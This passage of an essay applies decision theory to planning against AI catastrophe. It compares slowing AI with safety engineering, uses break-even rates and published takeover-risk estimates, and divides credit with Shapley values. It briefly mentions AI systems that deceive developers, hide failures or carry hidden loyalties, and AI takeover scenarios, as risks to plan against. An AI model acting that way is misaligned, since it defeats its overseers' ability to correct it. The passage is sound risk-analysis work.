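The figure of 25% is as hard to estimate as the ten-point shift it replaces, and it can't be derived from a forecast of arrival dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for Savage. He wanted to infer a person's beliefs from her preferences, but his method assumes she thinks the states are independent of her options, which is already a belief. Someone planning for AI isn't trying to discover her own beliefs, so this circularity isn't a problem for her. But before she calculates anything, she has to decide which facts her options can't change.

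Jeffrey preferred to keep the same states and let their probabilities vary with the act. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recalls that Jeffrey wanted to handle states that depend on a person's acts without appealing to causation. He replaced P(S), the probability of a state, with P(S | A), its probability given that the person chooses A. The disarmament table does this by giving war one probability if the nation arms and another if it disarms. An AI planner could likewise keep her scenarios sorted by date and write down a separate forecast for each option.

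She would have to be careful, because a conditional probability also reflects what an act is evidence of. Titelbaum imagines someone who hesitates over a third cocktail. People who order a third are more likely to have addictive personalities, and so more likely to become smokers. But the cocktail doesn't cause the personality, so turning it down won't stop anyone from becoming a smoker. A forecaster could make a similar mistake about AI treaties. If governments tend to sign them only after a frightening accident, when powerful AI is already close, then early arrival might be more likely in futures with a treaty than in futures without one, even if every treaty delayed AI. The planner needs to know when AI would arrive if she helped bring about the treaty and everything outside her influence stayed the same.

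### Which facts about AI are fixed?

The technical difficulty of alignment is close to act-independent. Suppose a certain way of training AI either does or doesn't produce systems that deceive their developers. Researchers can find out which and change what everyone believes, but no treaty or campaign can change whether that training method produces deceptive systems.

A planner can safely sort scenarios by technical difficulty, even if one of her options is to slow AI down. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being moderately hard and a 20% chance of being extremely hard. Five extra years might lower the risk of disaster by 12 percentage points if alignment is moderately hard, by 3 if it is extremely hard, and by 1 if it is easy, because developers would probably have succeeded anyway. The expected gain is 6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 6.9 points. Leverage weighting counts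 this gain in full because AI's arrival date is part of the result of her choice rather than part of the scenario. About 87% of the gain comes from the moderately hard case, so she can reasonably plan mostly for that one.

Technical difficulty is nearly, but not fully, act-independent, because the problem developers face depends on what kind of AI they build. Forethought contrasts today's systems, which learn from human text before any further training, with a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games like Starcraft. It would probably be much harder to get the second kind to understand and adopt human goals. The difficulty of aligning each kind is fixed, but the arrival date affects which kind developers are using when AI becomes superhuman. MacAskill and Taylor think an early arrival is especially likely to come from today's methods. A planner considering a long delay should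 therefore treat the difficulty of each method as fixed and ask how the delay would change which method developers use.

Arrival dates depend on both fixed and changeable facts. The computing power needed to automate AI research with a given method doesn't depend on policy, but how soon a company has that much depends on investment, chip supply and what governments permit. The number of rivals can also be changed, since companies can merge and states can restrict who buys advanced chips. Advocates are trying to increase political will. How much anyone can change these things is an empirical question, but a planner comparing ways to change them can't assume they are fixed.

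A scenario may be hard because alignment is technically difficult, or because developers are in a race and have no time to be careful. In the diplomacy table, all the difficulty comes from the race, so an agreement can remove the hard scenario altogether. If 10 of the hard scenario's 40 percentage points came from technical difficulty that no agreement could remove, a successful agreement would shift only 30 points. It would then lower the risk by 12 points instead of 16, and the expected gain from diplomacy would fall from 4 points to 3. Two people who agree that there is a 40% chance of a hard scenario can therefore disagree about the value of slowing AI because they disagree about why the scenario would be hard.

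### Does leverage mean an action's total effect?

Defenders of leverage weighting can reply that the objection applies only to a misuse of the method, which is no reason to abandon it. People still use expected value even though a student could misuse it to avoid studying. Under the rule in Ladish's thread, people should consider the difference they can make, and making a disaster less likely is surely a difference. On this view, leverage properly means everything an action changes, including the probabilities. Savage's theory, which underlies the method, has always required states that don't depend on the person's options. Applying leverage weighting to arrival dates while deciding whether to delay AI violates that requirement, because the decision affects the dates.

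The reply is mathematically correct, as the tables with better states show, but people in this field have defined the term differently. The Forethought definition is conditional on one timeline, and one participant in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* likewise listed the influence and ability a person expects to have "as an individual in that timeline". The participant expected to have little of either if AI came within about four years, so they planned to concentrate on later dates, with less weight on those near the end of their life. That is a sensible way to decide what to learn, but it takes each timeline as given.

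There is also a mathematical difficulty with redefining leverage as the total effect while keeping the old scenarios. A total effect belongs to the future as a whole, so it makes no sense to multiply it by the probability of one scenario. The planner could try to break it down, by comparing what each scenario contributes to the total before and after the action. In the diplomacy example, the answer depends on what she counts:

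| Scenario | Disaster before | Disaster after | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 points | 15 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Easier | 6 points | 7 points | 54 points | 63 points |
| Total | 26 points | 22 points | 74 points | 78 points |

Counting disasters and counting survival both give a total benefit of four points, but they place it in different scenarios. If she counts disasters, the hard scenario contributes five points less to the chance of disaster and the easier one contributes one point more, so the benefit seems to come from the hard scenario. If she counts survival, the easier scenario contributes nine points more to the chance of survival and the hard one contributes five points less, so the benefit seems to come from the easier scenario. People started using leverage to decide which scenario to aim at, and they can't use the broader definition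 for that unless they also switch to act-independent states.

A broader definition also doesn't help a planner who chose a scenario first and so never listed diplomacy among her options. Titelbaum begins a decision problem with a set of acts from which the person must choose exactly one, and Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas score only the acts in that set.

### When one person's effect is too small to matter

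Most people who use leverage weighting are deciding how to spend their own time and don't expect to change the date of AI's arrival by much. This doesn't by itself show that individuals can treat the scenarios as fixed and leave probability shifts to governments.

But an individual's effect within each scenario is tiny too. Suppose the diplomacy and the safety project in the example each take a thousand people, and each diplomat shifts the scenarios' probabilities by 0.01 percentage points. Each diplomat then lowers the total risk by 0.004 percentage points, and each safety researcher lowers it by 0.0004. Both effects are tiny, but the diplomat's is ten times the researcher's, so a person who rounds only the diplomat's effect down to zero will choose the wrong job.

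Leverage weighting is still correct when the options' effect on probabilities is small compared with their other effects. This is probably true for a researcher choosing between two ways of detecting deception in AI systems, so she can weight by leverage. The same goes for tlevin's example of the master's degree, as long as the student plans to do similar work with or without it. But if the degree would lead to a career negotiating limits on AI, and skipping it would lead to one in technical research, the effect on probabilities may be the main difference.

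Some effects are all or nothing. A treaty might pass only if it has enough support, so most campaigners will make no difference and a few will be decisive. Suppose a treaty would shift the probability by ten percentage points, and the number of campaigners it needs is equally likely to be anything from one to a thousand. Each of the first thousand campaigners then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive, so the expected shift per person is again a hundredth of a point. The calculation changes if people know more about the threshold. Another campaigner adds nothing if the treaty already has enough, or if it certainly needs a hundred thousand and only a thousand are available. Contributions can also cancel out, as when two groups lobby for incompatible agreements.

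A person may also leave out a small effect because the benefit goes to somebody else. *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) discusses an example, a tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't see the device, so it doesn't protect the car it is in. It only gives the owner a better chance of recovering the car, perhaps in pieces. But if many people in an area have one, thieves may stay away from the area. An owner who considers only how the device would help her after a theft leaves out its effect on the probability of theft. Her neighbours receive nearly all of that benefit, so she has little reason to pay for it, whether many of them have the device or none do. Ignoring the effect may be sensible for someone who cares only about her own car, but people trying to lower the risk of a global catastrophe can't justify ignoring it on those grounds, because they count benefits to everyone.

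Someone who goes into advocacy might reason that many people think as she does, so if she makes this choice, they probably will too. Under causal decision theory, she can't count the effects of their work as effects of her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who think exactly alike and have to decide separately whether to cooperate. One person's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the other to do so. The advocate should therefore count only the effect of her own choice, which is a hundredth of a percentage point.

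A funder or careers adviser is in a different position because other people act on its recommendations. If a thousand people would follow its advice, that advice causes what they do, so their combined effect on the probabilities is part of its decision. Advice that treats arrival dates as fixed could lose the whole ten-point shift, even though each person who follows it loses only a thousandth of that.

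## How much is a lower chance of the hard scenario worth against a gain inside it?

Suppose a planner can fund only one of two projects. Diplomats expect to make the hard scenario slightly less likely, and engineers expect to make it slightly less dangerous. To choose, she needs to know how many percentage points of risk reduction inside the hard scenario are worth as much as a one-percentage-point drop in its probability.

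Let p be the hard scenario's probability, h its risk of disaster and e the risk in the easier scenario. Moving a probability of δ from the hard scenario to the easier one lowers the total risk by δ × (h − e), because the futures that move still face the risk e. Cutting the risk inside the hard scenario by r lowers the total risk by p × r, because the cut helps only if that scenario occurs. The two are equal when:

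r ÷ δ = (h − e) ÷ p

The break-even rate is the difference in risk between the two scenarios divided by the probability of the hard one. In the invented example, the hard scenario has a 40% probability and a 50% risk, and the easier one has a 10% risk, so the rate is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4 = 1. Lowering the hard scenario's probability by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as lowering the risk inside it by one point. If the budget would buy either a two-point cut in probability or a 1.5-point cut in risk, the planner should fund the diplomats, who lower the probability.

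The rate is exactly 1 only because of the numbers in this example. If the hard scenario had a probability of 10%, the rate would be 4, because the engineers' work would matter in only one future out of ten. At 80%, it would be 0.5. A point of prevention is therefore worth more, relative to a point of gain inside the hard scenario, when that scenario is unlikely. But there is also less probability to remove, and going from 10% to 9% may be much harder than going from 80% to 79%.

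The rate falls to zero if the easier scenario is no safer than the hard one. This might happen if an agreement turned a race between five companies into an equally reckless race between two governments.

### Points, percentages and odds

People often describe their goals in proportions, such as halving the chance of a race, and this changes the comparison even though the world is the same. In the example, cutting the hard scenario's probability by a tenth takes it from 40% to 36%, which saves 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points of total risk. Cutting the risk within the hard scenario by a tenth takes it from 50% to 45%, which saves 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, so the engineers now look better.

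With equal proportional cuts, prevention saves (h − e) ÷ h as much as preparation does, or 80% as much here. The hard scenario's probability cancels out of this ratio. The two save the same amount only if the easier scenario has no risk, because otherwise some of the futures that avoid the hard scenario still end in disaster. If the easier scenario had a risk of 25%, prevention would save half as much as preparation.

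A third unit is odds, which the derivation of the d(1 − d) formula used. Halving the odds of the hard scenario takes its probability from 40% to 25%, which lowers the overall risk of disaster by 6 points. Halving the odds of disaster inside it takes that risk from 50% to 33%, which lowers the overall risk by 6.7 points. But if the hard scenario had a probability of 90%, halving its odds would lower the overall risk by only 3.3 points, against 15 for halving the odds of disaster inside it. Someone who thinks that the race is almost certain and that effort acts on odds therefore has a good reason to prepare for it.

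The choice of unit can't show which kind of work is better, because no general rule makes a point, a 10% cut or a halving of the odds equally hard to achieve in both cases. The planner can use whichever unit makes an effort easiest to estimate, as long as she converts every estimate into points of total risk before comparing them. Mixing units would distort the comparison. For example, if she records "a 10% cut in the chance of a race" as a ten-point cut, she credits the diplomats with cutting total risk by 4 points instead of 1.6.

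### How good are the futures that survive?

Counting only the risk of disaster treats all surviving futures as equally good. As described earlier, MacAskill and Taylor instead multiply the chance of avoiding takeover, s, by the value of the future when humanity avoids it, v. With a subscript 0 for the hard scenario and 1 for the scenario that gains probability, one point moved between them is worth this many points of takeover-risk reduction inside the hard scenario:

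(s₁v₁ − s₀v₀) ÷ (p₀v₀)

The Forethought estimates of v given earlier come from multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on none of the dangers in the rows above it having happened.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than twenty people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
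| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The first row combines a falling risk from the United States with a rising risk from China. Taylor thinks the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it, falls from 85% in 2027 to 35% in 2045. The chance of a coup following such an advantage also falls, from 22% to 7%. But China's chance of gaining one rises from 10% to 50%, and she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power in that case at about half. The middle date does best because American coups have become less likely by then and Chinese dominance is still less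 likely than it will be later.

MacAskill's products are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is less optimistic that people with good enough values will hold power. This doesn't affect the break-even rate, which depends only on the ratio between the products at different dates. A planner who disagrees with both of them about how good the future will be can still use their ratios.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two probabilities, about values and reflection. With just the first two, 2035 would be better by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's, instead of 29% and 54%. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about reflection. Both consider the method more important than the numbers. Before the exercise they expected later arrival to be better, but they changed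 their minds, largely because they had underrated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes.

Forethought doesn't publish survival chances for the three dates, so the rest of the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 75% if it happens in 2035 and 85% if it happens in 2045, and that the 2027 scenario has a probability of 20%. The table shows how many percentage points takeover risk would have to fall within the 2027 scenario to match the benefit of moving one percentage point of probability out of that scenario.

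| Probability moves to | Counting survival only | With Taylor's values | With MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2045 | 1.25 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Taylor's 1.8 starts from the 75% survival chance in 2035. Multiplying that by 0.27/0.21 gives 0.96, subtracting the 60% survival chance in 2027 leaves 0.36, and dividing by the 20% probability gives 1.8.

A planner who counts only survival would prefer the longer delay, but the shorter delay is better on both sets of figures once the value of the future is included. For Taylor, the move to 2045 is slightly harmful, because the extra survivors live in futures that are a third less valuable than those after 2027. But with the recalculated product of nearly 0.16 for 2045, the result becomes slightly positive, at about 0.2.

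The results depend as much on the assumptions as on the published values. If survival were 60% at both dates, moving a point of probability to 2035 would still be worth 0.9 points on Taylor's figures and 1.6 on MacAskill's, only because the surviving futures would be better. Halving the probability of the 2027 scenario to 10% would double every entry in the table.

The values also depend on a moral assumption. MacAskill and Taylor assume for simplicity that nearly all the expected value lies in near-best futures, so a comfortable but mediocre future has almost no value. Someone who thinks that most surviving futures are about equally good should use the survival-only column, where a longer delay is better.

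### Late by nature and late by policy

The weakest step is using these values to judge a treaty that delays AI, because they describe worlds where AI happens to come late. Even if AI would arrive at the same time either way, the treaty's delay depends on keeping the treaty in force.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect slower progress after a naturally late arrival. The late arrival suggests that AI is hard to improve. It also suggests that better software didn't drive rapid improvement, since software can probably do that sooner and faster than building more chip factories can. A delay caused by a treaty doesn't suggest that AI is hard to improve or that the software route failed.

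A treaty might even lead to faster progress once it ended, because computing power would have accumulated in the meantime. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo estimates that if a deal broke down, the new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as it would have had without it. He therefore wants any agreement to provide for destroying the data centres built after it came into force.

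The extra years of science and experience would carry over, but AI safety research might progress less in those years than Forethought's 2035 scenario assumes. If a treaty froze AI at its current level, researchers couldn't study more capable systems.

A slowdown could increase or decrease China's influence. Forethought expects China to gain ground by 2035 mainly because its companies and chip industry would have time to catch up. If the United States slowed down alone, China might catch up faster, while a joint agreement could limit both countries.

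Suppose a 2035 scenario brought about by a treaty gets only half of the improvement over 2027, both in survival and in the value of the future. The chance of avoiding takeover is then 67.5% instead of 75%, and v is 0.24 for Taylor and 0.056 for MacAskill. Moving a point of probability from 2027 to 2035 is worth 0.9 points of risk reduction on Taylor's figures and 1.3 on MacAskill's, slightly less than half as much as before. If half the survival gain carries over but the surviving futures are no better than after 2027, moving a point is worth about 0.4 points of risk reduction on both sets of figures.

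A deliberate delay could also do better than a natural one. Late arrival only makes slow progress after automation more likely, but a treaty could require progress to be slow. The treaty could also require developers to publish how they train their systems, which would make it harder to hide loyalties in them. Estimates for specific policies are therefore more useful here than estimates for arrival dates.

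### What does a year of delay save?

Few people have tried to estimate the value of a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) pointed out that researchers had studied when transformative AI might arrive but had seldom asked how the date affects existential risk.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives a simple way to estimate the value of starting a plan to prevent AI from destroying the world n years earlier. The head start matters only if the disaster would have happened between the earlier and later completion dates. If the yearly probability of disaster around that time is f, starting earlier reduces the total probability by roughly f × n. The post puts this reduction at n/2 or n/3 percentage points, so f is between a third and half a percentage point a year. Postponing AI by n years without changing the plan's completion date would have much the same effect.

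The post assumed only that AGI would probably arrive this century. Forecasts have since become more concentrated. Greenblatt gives even odds of automated AI research within five years, which averages ten percentage points a year. If we assume that disaster would follow in 30% of those cases, f would be three percentage points, and a year would be worth six to nine times as much as the post estimated. But this holds only if the plan works and is due within those five years. If the plan would take decades anyway, one year makes little difference.

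Forecasters can also compare whole policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

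Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how the alternatives would turn out if governments or companies attempted them from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer on a consulting firm's website, reproduces Lifland's median estimates. "Takeoff" here is the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column is the chance of a great future divided by the chance of avoiding takeover.

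| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Great future, given no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% |
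| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% |

From Plan D to Plan A, the takeoff lengthens by five years and takeover risk falls by 47 points, an average of about nine points per extra year. The extra time explains only part of that drop. Plan C's takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet its risk is 15 points lower, presumably because the leading company takes safety more seriously. Plan A also involves much more safety work, with a million researcher-years instead of 200 and 200,000 times as much computing power. A government that gained the five years without the research would reduce the risk by much less than 47 points.

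The authors disagree mostly about how dangerous the race is. According to Hamamoto, their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. These ranges imply that Plan A improves the chance by at most 26 percentage points on Greenblatt's estimates and by at least 60 on Kokotajlo's. Lifland says he is not at all confident in his exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

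His estimates help with the problem of natural and deliberate lateness because they all concern deliberate choices. He estimates that surviving futures are about 1.5 times as likely to be great under Plan A as under Plan D. MacAskill and Taylor's ratios for 2035 against 2027 were 1.3 and 1.5, for a similar though not identical idea of a very good future. The agreement between these rough guesses is weak evidence that a well-designed delay would keep the benefits of a natural one.

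Lifland puts the probability of Plan D at 25%. If the goal is a great future, moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A is then worth as much as reducing takeover risk inside Plan D by (0.42 − 0.10) ÷ (0.25 × 0.40) = 3.2 points. With Larsen's probability of 50%, it would be worth 1.6 points. Both figures are approximate because expected values require means and Lifland gives medians.

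Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had earlier estimated a takeover risk of 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, rising to 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The 68-point difference averages nearly seven points for each of the ten years, though time isn't its only cause. He still concluded that most effort should go towards improving the plans that have less political support. Someone who expects to have almost no effect on which scenario happens can accept a high break-even rate and still prepare for the race.

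An average saving per year of delay is also a poor guide to what the first few months would save. Kokotajlo argues in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a few months are probably too short, because developers may need to stop several times, redesign their systems and repeat training runs. A capable system with the wrong goals could also hide some failures until it was too late. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research, but he thinks the problem could be solved in a decade with large numbers of trustworthy human-level AI researchers. On this view, a delay may save very little unless it is long enough to finish the work.

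In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a smoother curve, in which the risk of a disastrous launch declines gradually as safety research advances, and asks how long to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by ten percentage points and the fifth by about four. In most of his cases, it is best to launch immediately or wait less than ten years. Very fast progress soon removes the need to wait, while very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify a long delay.

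Bostrom's model can be used to calculate how much risk a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile, but not how much it would remove, because his rates of progress are assumptions. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about forty years left on average and might live for around 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Forty years of remaining life is equivalent to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the launch risk is 20%, people have an 80% chance at a very long life, and waiting a year reduces that chance by about 2.5% of its value, or two percentage points. The delay therefore has to lower the launch risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

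The threshold is far lower for someone who counts all future generations, because ordinary deaths don't prevent humanity from having a good future. They would weigh the benefit of waiting against the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* includes this background risk along with the risk from AI and the rate at which safety improves. With an invented background risk of 0.1% a year and the same 20% launch risk, a year's wait would need to reduce the launch risk by only 0.08 percentage points. Reductions as large as those in Lifland's table would justify a delay on either view, but the smaller ones in *The benefit of intervening sooner* would justify it only for someone who counts all future generations.

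### How to score the options

A planner can avoid most of these problems by scoring an option's effect on probabilities separately from its effect on outcomes. She first lists the scenarios, keeping "late because AI is hard to improve" apart from "late because of a treaty". She then estimates how each option would change each scenario's probability and outcome, relative to the same baseline. The changes in probability must add up to zero, so if an option makes the hard scenario less likely, she has to decide which other scenarios become more likely.

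Each estimate should be a range with a mean. The next table gives these for three invented options with the same budget, using the original example. The safety project lowers the risk inside the hard scenario by 0.5 to 2 points, with a mean of 1. Mandatory safety testing lowers it by 0.25 to 0.75 points, with a mean of 0.5, and also slows the race enough to move 0.5 to 1.5 points of probability to the easier scenario, with a mean of 1. Diplomacy might move up to 6 points of probability out of the hard scenario, or backfire and move 2 points into it, with a mean of 2 points out. Each entry is the reduction in total risk, in points, with the mean in brackets.

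| Option | Gain within scenarios | Probability shift | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety project | 0.2 to 0.8 (0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.8 (0.4) |
| Mandatory testing | 0.1 to 0.3 (0.2) | 0.2 to 0.6 (0.4) | −0.01 to 0 | 0.3 to 0.9 (0.6) |
| Diplomacy | 0 | −0.8 to 2.4 (0.8) | 0 | −0.8 to 2.4 (0.8) |

The interaction for testing is negative because making the hard scenario safer slightly reduces the value of avoiding it. It is tiny here, but it grows when both effects are large. The total for testing adds the low ends together and the high ends together, which assumes that both effects turn out badly or both turn out well. If the effects are independent, the total will usually be nearer the middle of the range.

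Leverage weighting would use only the first column, which ranks the safety project first and diplomacy last. The totals reverse that order. If surviving futures differ in quality, the planner can keep the same columns but measure them in s × v instead of points of risk. Losses from waiting then lower the value of the delayed scenario.

A planner who wants the lowest expected risk should choose the option with the highest mean, and can use the ranges to decide which estimates to check first. Diplomacy has the highest mean, but it is the only option that might increase the risk. At a break-even rate of 1, it beats the safety project if it moves more than one point of probability on average, and mandatory testing if it moves more than about one and a half points. She estimates that it moves two, so a fairly small error could change the decision.

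## How should credit be divided when both kinds of work are done?

Suppose the planner can fund both diplomacy and safety engineering. In the invented example, diplomacy lowers the hard scenario's probability from 40% to 30%, and engineering lowers the risk of disaster in that scenario from 50% to 40%. Either programme alone cuts the total risk from 26% to 22%. Together they cut it to 19% (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1). The separate reductions add up to eight percentage points, but the joint reduction is only seven.

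The missing percentage point is the interaction term, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In about one future in a hundred, the diplomats prevent a disaster that the engineers would have prevented anyway. Crediting each programme with everything it would have achieved alone counts that future twice.

### Three ways to share the saving

The planner could credit each programme with the value it would add if it came first, the value it would add if it came last, or the average of the two.

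| Rule | Diplomats | Engineers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if it came first | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| As if it came last | 3 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Average over both orders | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |

The credits add up to one point more than the real saving if each programme is treated as having come first, and one point less if each is treated as having come last. Averaging each programme's two credits gives the correct total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. With more than two contributors, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which they could have joined.

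The shares are equal here only because the two programmes are equally effective. Suppose the diplomats instead lower the hard scenario's probability to 20%, and the engineers lower the risk inside it to 20%. Alone, the diplomats save 8 points and the engineers 12, but together they save only 14. The diplomats add 2 points if they join last, and the engineers add 6 if they do. The Shapley values are therefore 5 points for the diplomats and 9 for the engineers.

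*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) defends the average against the measure that many effective altruists use, which is the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without them. That measure credits everyone as if they came last. It gives too little credit in the example, but too much when contributors need each other. Suppose a treaty would save four points and requires campaigns in both Washington and Beijing. Each campaign can claim all four points because the treaty would fail without it, so the claims add up to twice the benefit. The Shapley value gives each campaign two points. According to the EA Forum's *Shapley values* page, Shapley values add up to the total, give equal credit for equal contributions, and don't depend on who joined first.

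The planner still has to decide who counts as a contributor. Suppose the ten-point shift in the example needs both campaigns. If the planner treats them as two contributors alongside the engineers, averaging over the six possible orders gives each campaign 1.67 points and the engineers 3.67. If she treats the campaigns as one programme, the engineers get 3.5 points. The engineers did the same work in both cases, so a dispute over that sixth of a point may be about how to count organisations.

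### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians meet this problem when they compare populations. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of any given age are more likely to die there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference into a composition effect, which comes from the mix of ages, and a rate effect, which comes from the death rates at each age.

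Her method also works on the AI example. The futures before and after the two programmes are the two populations, the scenarios are the age groups, and the risks of disaster are the death rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a version with two components and another with three. The two-component version multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity. The hard scenario's average risk is 45% and the easier scenario's is 10%, so moving ten points of probability from the hard scenario to the easier one reduces the overall risk by 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.10), or 3.5 points. The hard scenario's average probability is 35%, so lowering its risk by ten points also reduces the overall risk by 3.5 points. These two reductions are the Shapley values. The three-component version credits each change with 4 points and reports the interaction, −1 point, separately.

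In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca independently published a more general method based on regression. Oaxaca used it to split the pay gap between men and women into a part that came from differences in the workers' characteristics and a part that came from differences in how the labour market rewarded those characteristics. He interpreted the second part as the effect of discrimination.

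A researcher using this method has to choose whose rewards to treat as the standard, and the choice affects the answer. In the AI example, the diplomats get four points and the engineers three if the probability shift is valued at the old risks, and these scores are swapped if it is valued at the new risks. Choosing a standard therefore amounts to choosing an order, and using the average of the old and new risks gives each group 3.5 points. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the Kitagawa and Oaxaca–Blinder methods agree exactly when the outcome is a yes or no, the characteristics are categories, and the researcher fits an ordinary linear regression with the same standard. The AI example fits these conditions, since a disaster either happens or doesn't and each future belongs to one scenario.

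The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* recommends splitting a difference into main effects with no interaction, because the results are easier to interpret. But a planner choosing what to fund has a reason to keep the interaction visible, because it shows how much less one programme will achieve if the other succeeds. A split of 3.5 plus 3.5 leaves out that information.

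Neither method shows who caused a change. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies Oaxaca–Blinder to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, interprets the composition part as a difference in exposure and the rest as a difference in vulnerability, but notes that the second part also includes the effects of unobserved factors. In the AI case, a chip shortage might have ended the race while the diplomats were still in talks. The composition effect would still be 3.5 points, though the diplomats would deserve no credit for it. Demographers can observe both of their populations, but nobody will ever observe the futures without the programmes, so both the change and its cause have to be estimated.

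### Praise and the next grant

The Shapley value is a reasonable rule for praise, or for sharing a prize between teams that have finished their work. The shares add up to exactly what the teams achieved together, and neither team can get a larger share by arguing that it started first.

A funder deciding on the next grant should consider how much it would reduce risk given the work already funded. Suppose the engineers already have their money and will succeed. A grant to the diplomats would then lower the total risk by three points, from 22% to 19%. If the same money could lower it by 3.2 points somewhere else, the funder should spend it there. If she used the diplomats' Shapley value of 3.5 instead, she would choose diplomacy and lose 0.2 points of risk reduction. Using their solo figure of 4 would lead to the same mistake and overstate the grant's value even more.

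The marginal effect depends on what other funders will do, and they may be waiting for each other to decide. Suppose one funder is considering the Washington campaign and another the Beijing campaign, and each could instead save three points with an unrelated project. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, each sees a four-point benefit, so both join in. Together they save four points, when the unrelated projects would have saved six. If they had compared their Shapley values of two points each with the three points from the alternative, they would have decided against the treaty. The EA Forum page recommends Shapley values to help prevent such coordination failures and the double counting behind them. But the funders could also solve the problem by talking to each other and comparing the joint totals, without dividing the credit at all.

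Marginal effects can also be hard to estimate from a charity's record. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that the movement's way of assessing charities relies on an assumption about the size of their benefits that is false in many contexts. For all-or-nothing efforts such as treaty campaigns, the average effect of past spending is a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar.

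### Success at one lowers the value of the other

Diplomacy and safety engineering are partial substitutes. Moving ten percentage points of probability out of the hard scenario lowers total risk by four points if the risk within that scenario is 50%, by two if engineers have already lowered it to 30%, and not at all if they have lowered it to 10%. Likewise, cutting the risk within the hard scenario by ten points lowers total risk by four points if that scenario has a probability of 40%, by two if it has a probability of 20%, and not at all if diplomats have ruled it out.

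This holds only for safety work that helps mainly in the hard scenario. The next table compares three invented safety projects, each measured with and without the diplomats' ten-point shift.

| Effect of the safety project | Saving without diplomacy | Saving with diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the hard scenario's risk from 50% to 40% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Cuts the risk in both scenarios by 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
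| Cuts the easier scenario's risk from 10% to 5% | 3 points | 3.5 points |

A technique that developers can use only when they have plenty of time would belong in the bottom row. Diplomacy makes such a technique more valuable because it makes it more likely that developers will have enough time to use it. A funder who supports slowing AI and also pays for safety research therefore has some reason to prefer research on techniques that take a long time, while a funder who expects diplomacy to fail should prefer techniques that work quickly.

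Substitution also affects how a budget should be split. If a second diplomatic programme could move another ten points of probability, two diplomatic programmes would save eight points, one more than a diplomatic programme and an engineering programme together. This is because the first programme's success makes engineering less valuable but doesn't reduce the value of each further point of diplomacy. The second programme will probably move fewer points than the first, since the easiest agreements come first. If it would move fewer than 7.5, it would save less than the three points engineering would, and the planner should fund the engineers instead.

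### Self-protection and self-insurance

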